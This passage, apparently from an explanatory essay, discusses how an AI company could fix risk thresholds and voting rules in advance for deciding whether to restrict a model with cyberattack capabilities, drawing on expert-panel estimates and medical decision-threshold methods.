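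The company therefore has to fix the cut-off and the formula together. A fixed formula offers little protection if someone can raise the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.30 after seeing a mean of 0.27. The company should also decide who is on the panel, what happens if someone abstains, and which estimates count if the experts answer twice.

OpenAI says it first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached the levels in it. That fixed the thresholds and the general response early, but left open how to weigh OpenAI's own successes against Irregular's failures. A company could settle this kind of question in advance by testing a draft rule on invented expert answers. If its leaders are uncomfortable that the rule would release a model that one expert puts at 0.90, they can change it before anyone has a stake in the result.

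A company can still allow for surprises, such as a broken test network, by letting a named person override the rule, as long as that person publishes the decision the rule would have produced and the reasons for overriding it. After several releases, anyone could see whether the overrides always favoured launching.

### When nobody can estimate the costs

Critics can fairly object that an exact cut-off is more precise than the evidence allows, because nobody knows how much harm a cyberattack made possible by an AI model would do, or how many flaws defenders would fail to repair without the model. But a company that releases a model has weighed these harms against each other, whether or not it wrote its judgement down. Releasing at a probability of 0.27, for example, makes sense only if a miss is less than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

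Nixon and colleagues turn the formula round for this reason. Instead of asking for the costs, they calculate how many times worse a miss must be to justify action:

$$r^* = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

In one of their examples, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Treating her makes sense only if wrongly withholding antibiotics is at least 16 times as bad as wrongly giving them. They can't put a number on either harm, but they are confident the ratio is below 16, so they would wait.

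This works well for a doctor with no stake in the answer, but someone at a company who already knows that the panel's estimate is 0.27 can declare a ratio, such as 2.5, that gives the decision they want. The board should therefore decide before it sees the estimate whether it would restrict the model at each of several possible values, such as 5% and 10%.

Jacobs and colleagues tried a method that produces a cut-off directly. Groups of postgraduate students with health care experience listed and discussed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act. Each student then divided 100 points among those harms. The cut-off is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly. A company could do the same with its security staff, outside defenders and people who speak for likely victims.

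The results were usable but not very stable. One group's cut-off for switching HIV patients to a second treatment was 24%, and another's was 46%, or 42% when its members divided the points again. On the invented panel, a company using the mean would restrict the model under the first group's cut-off and release it under the second's. The cut-off also depended on how people were asked. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, weighing the harms gave cut-offs of 50% or more, while the students' decisions about written patient cases implied 36%. A board that uses the points method should probably also decide a few invented cases and investigate any large gap between the two cut-offs.

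Choosing a rule often takes only a rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Li and Hai recommend checking which rule stays best across the plausible range. With the five independent experts and one model in five over the threshold, requiring three votes is best if a miss is 0.7 to 6 times as bad as a false alarm, two votes if it is 6 to 58 times as bad, and one vote if it is 58 to about 540 times as bad. Board members who disagree over whether a miss is 10 or 50 times as bad can still agree to require two votes.

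The share of models that have crossed the threshold is also uncertain. If it were one in 20 instead of one in five, requiring two votes would be best only for cost ratios from about 29 to 275, so a company with a ratio of ten should require three. The experts' error rates are uncertain too, because too few models have clearly crossed a cyber threshold for anyone to measure how often experts recognise such a model.

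The objection is strongest when the plausible range is very wide, say from three to 100, because each of the three rules is then best somewhere in it. The company can still look for the rule that would do the least damage if its guess about the costs were wrong. In the example with independent experts, requiring two votes would never cost more than 1.6 times as much as the best rule, while requiring one could cost 3.7 times as much and requiring three could cost 5.6 times as much.
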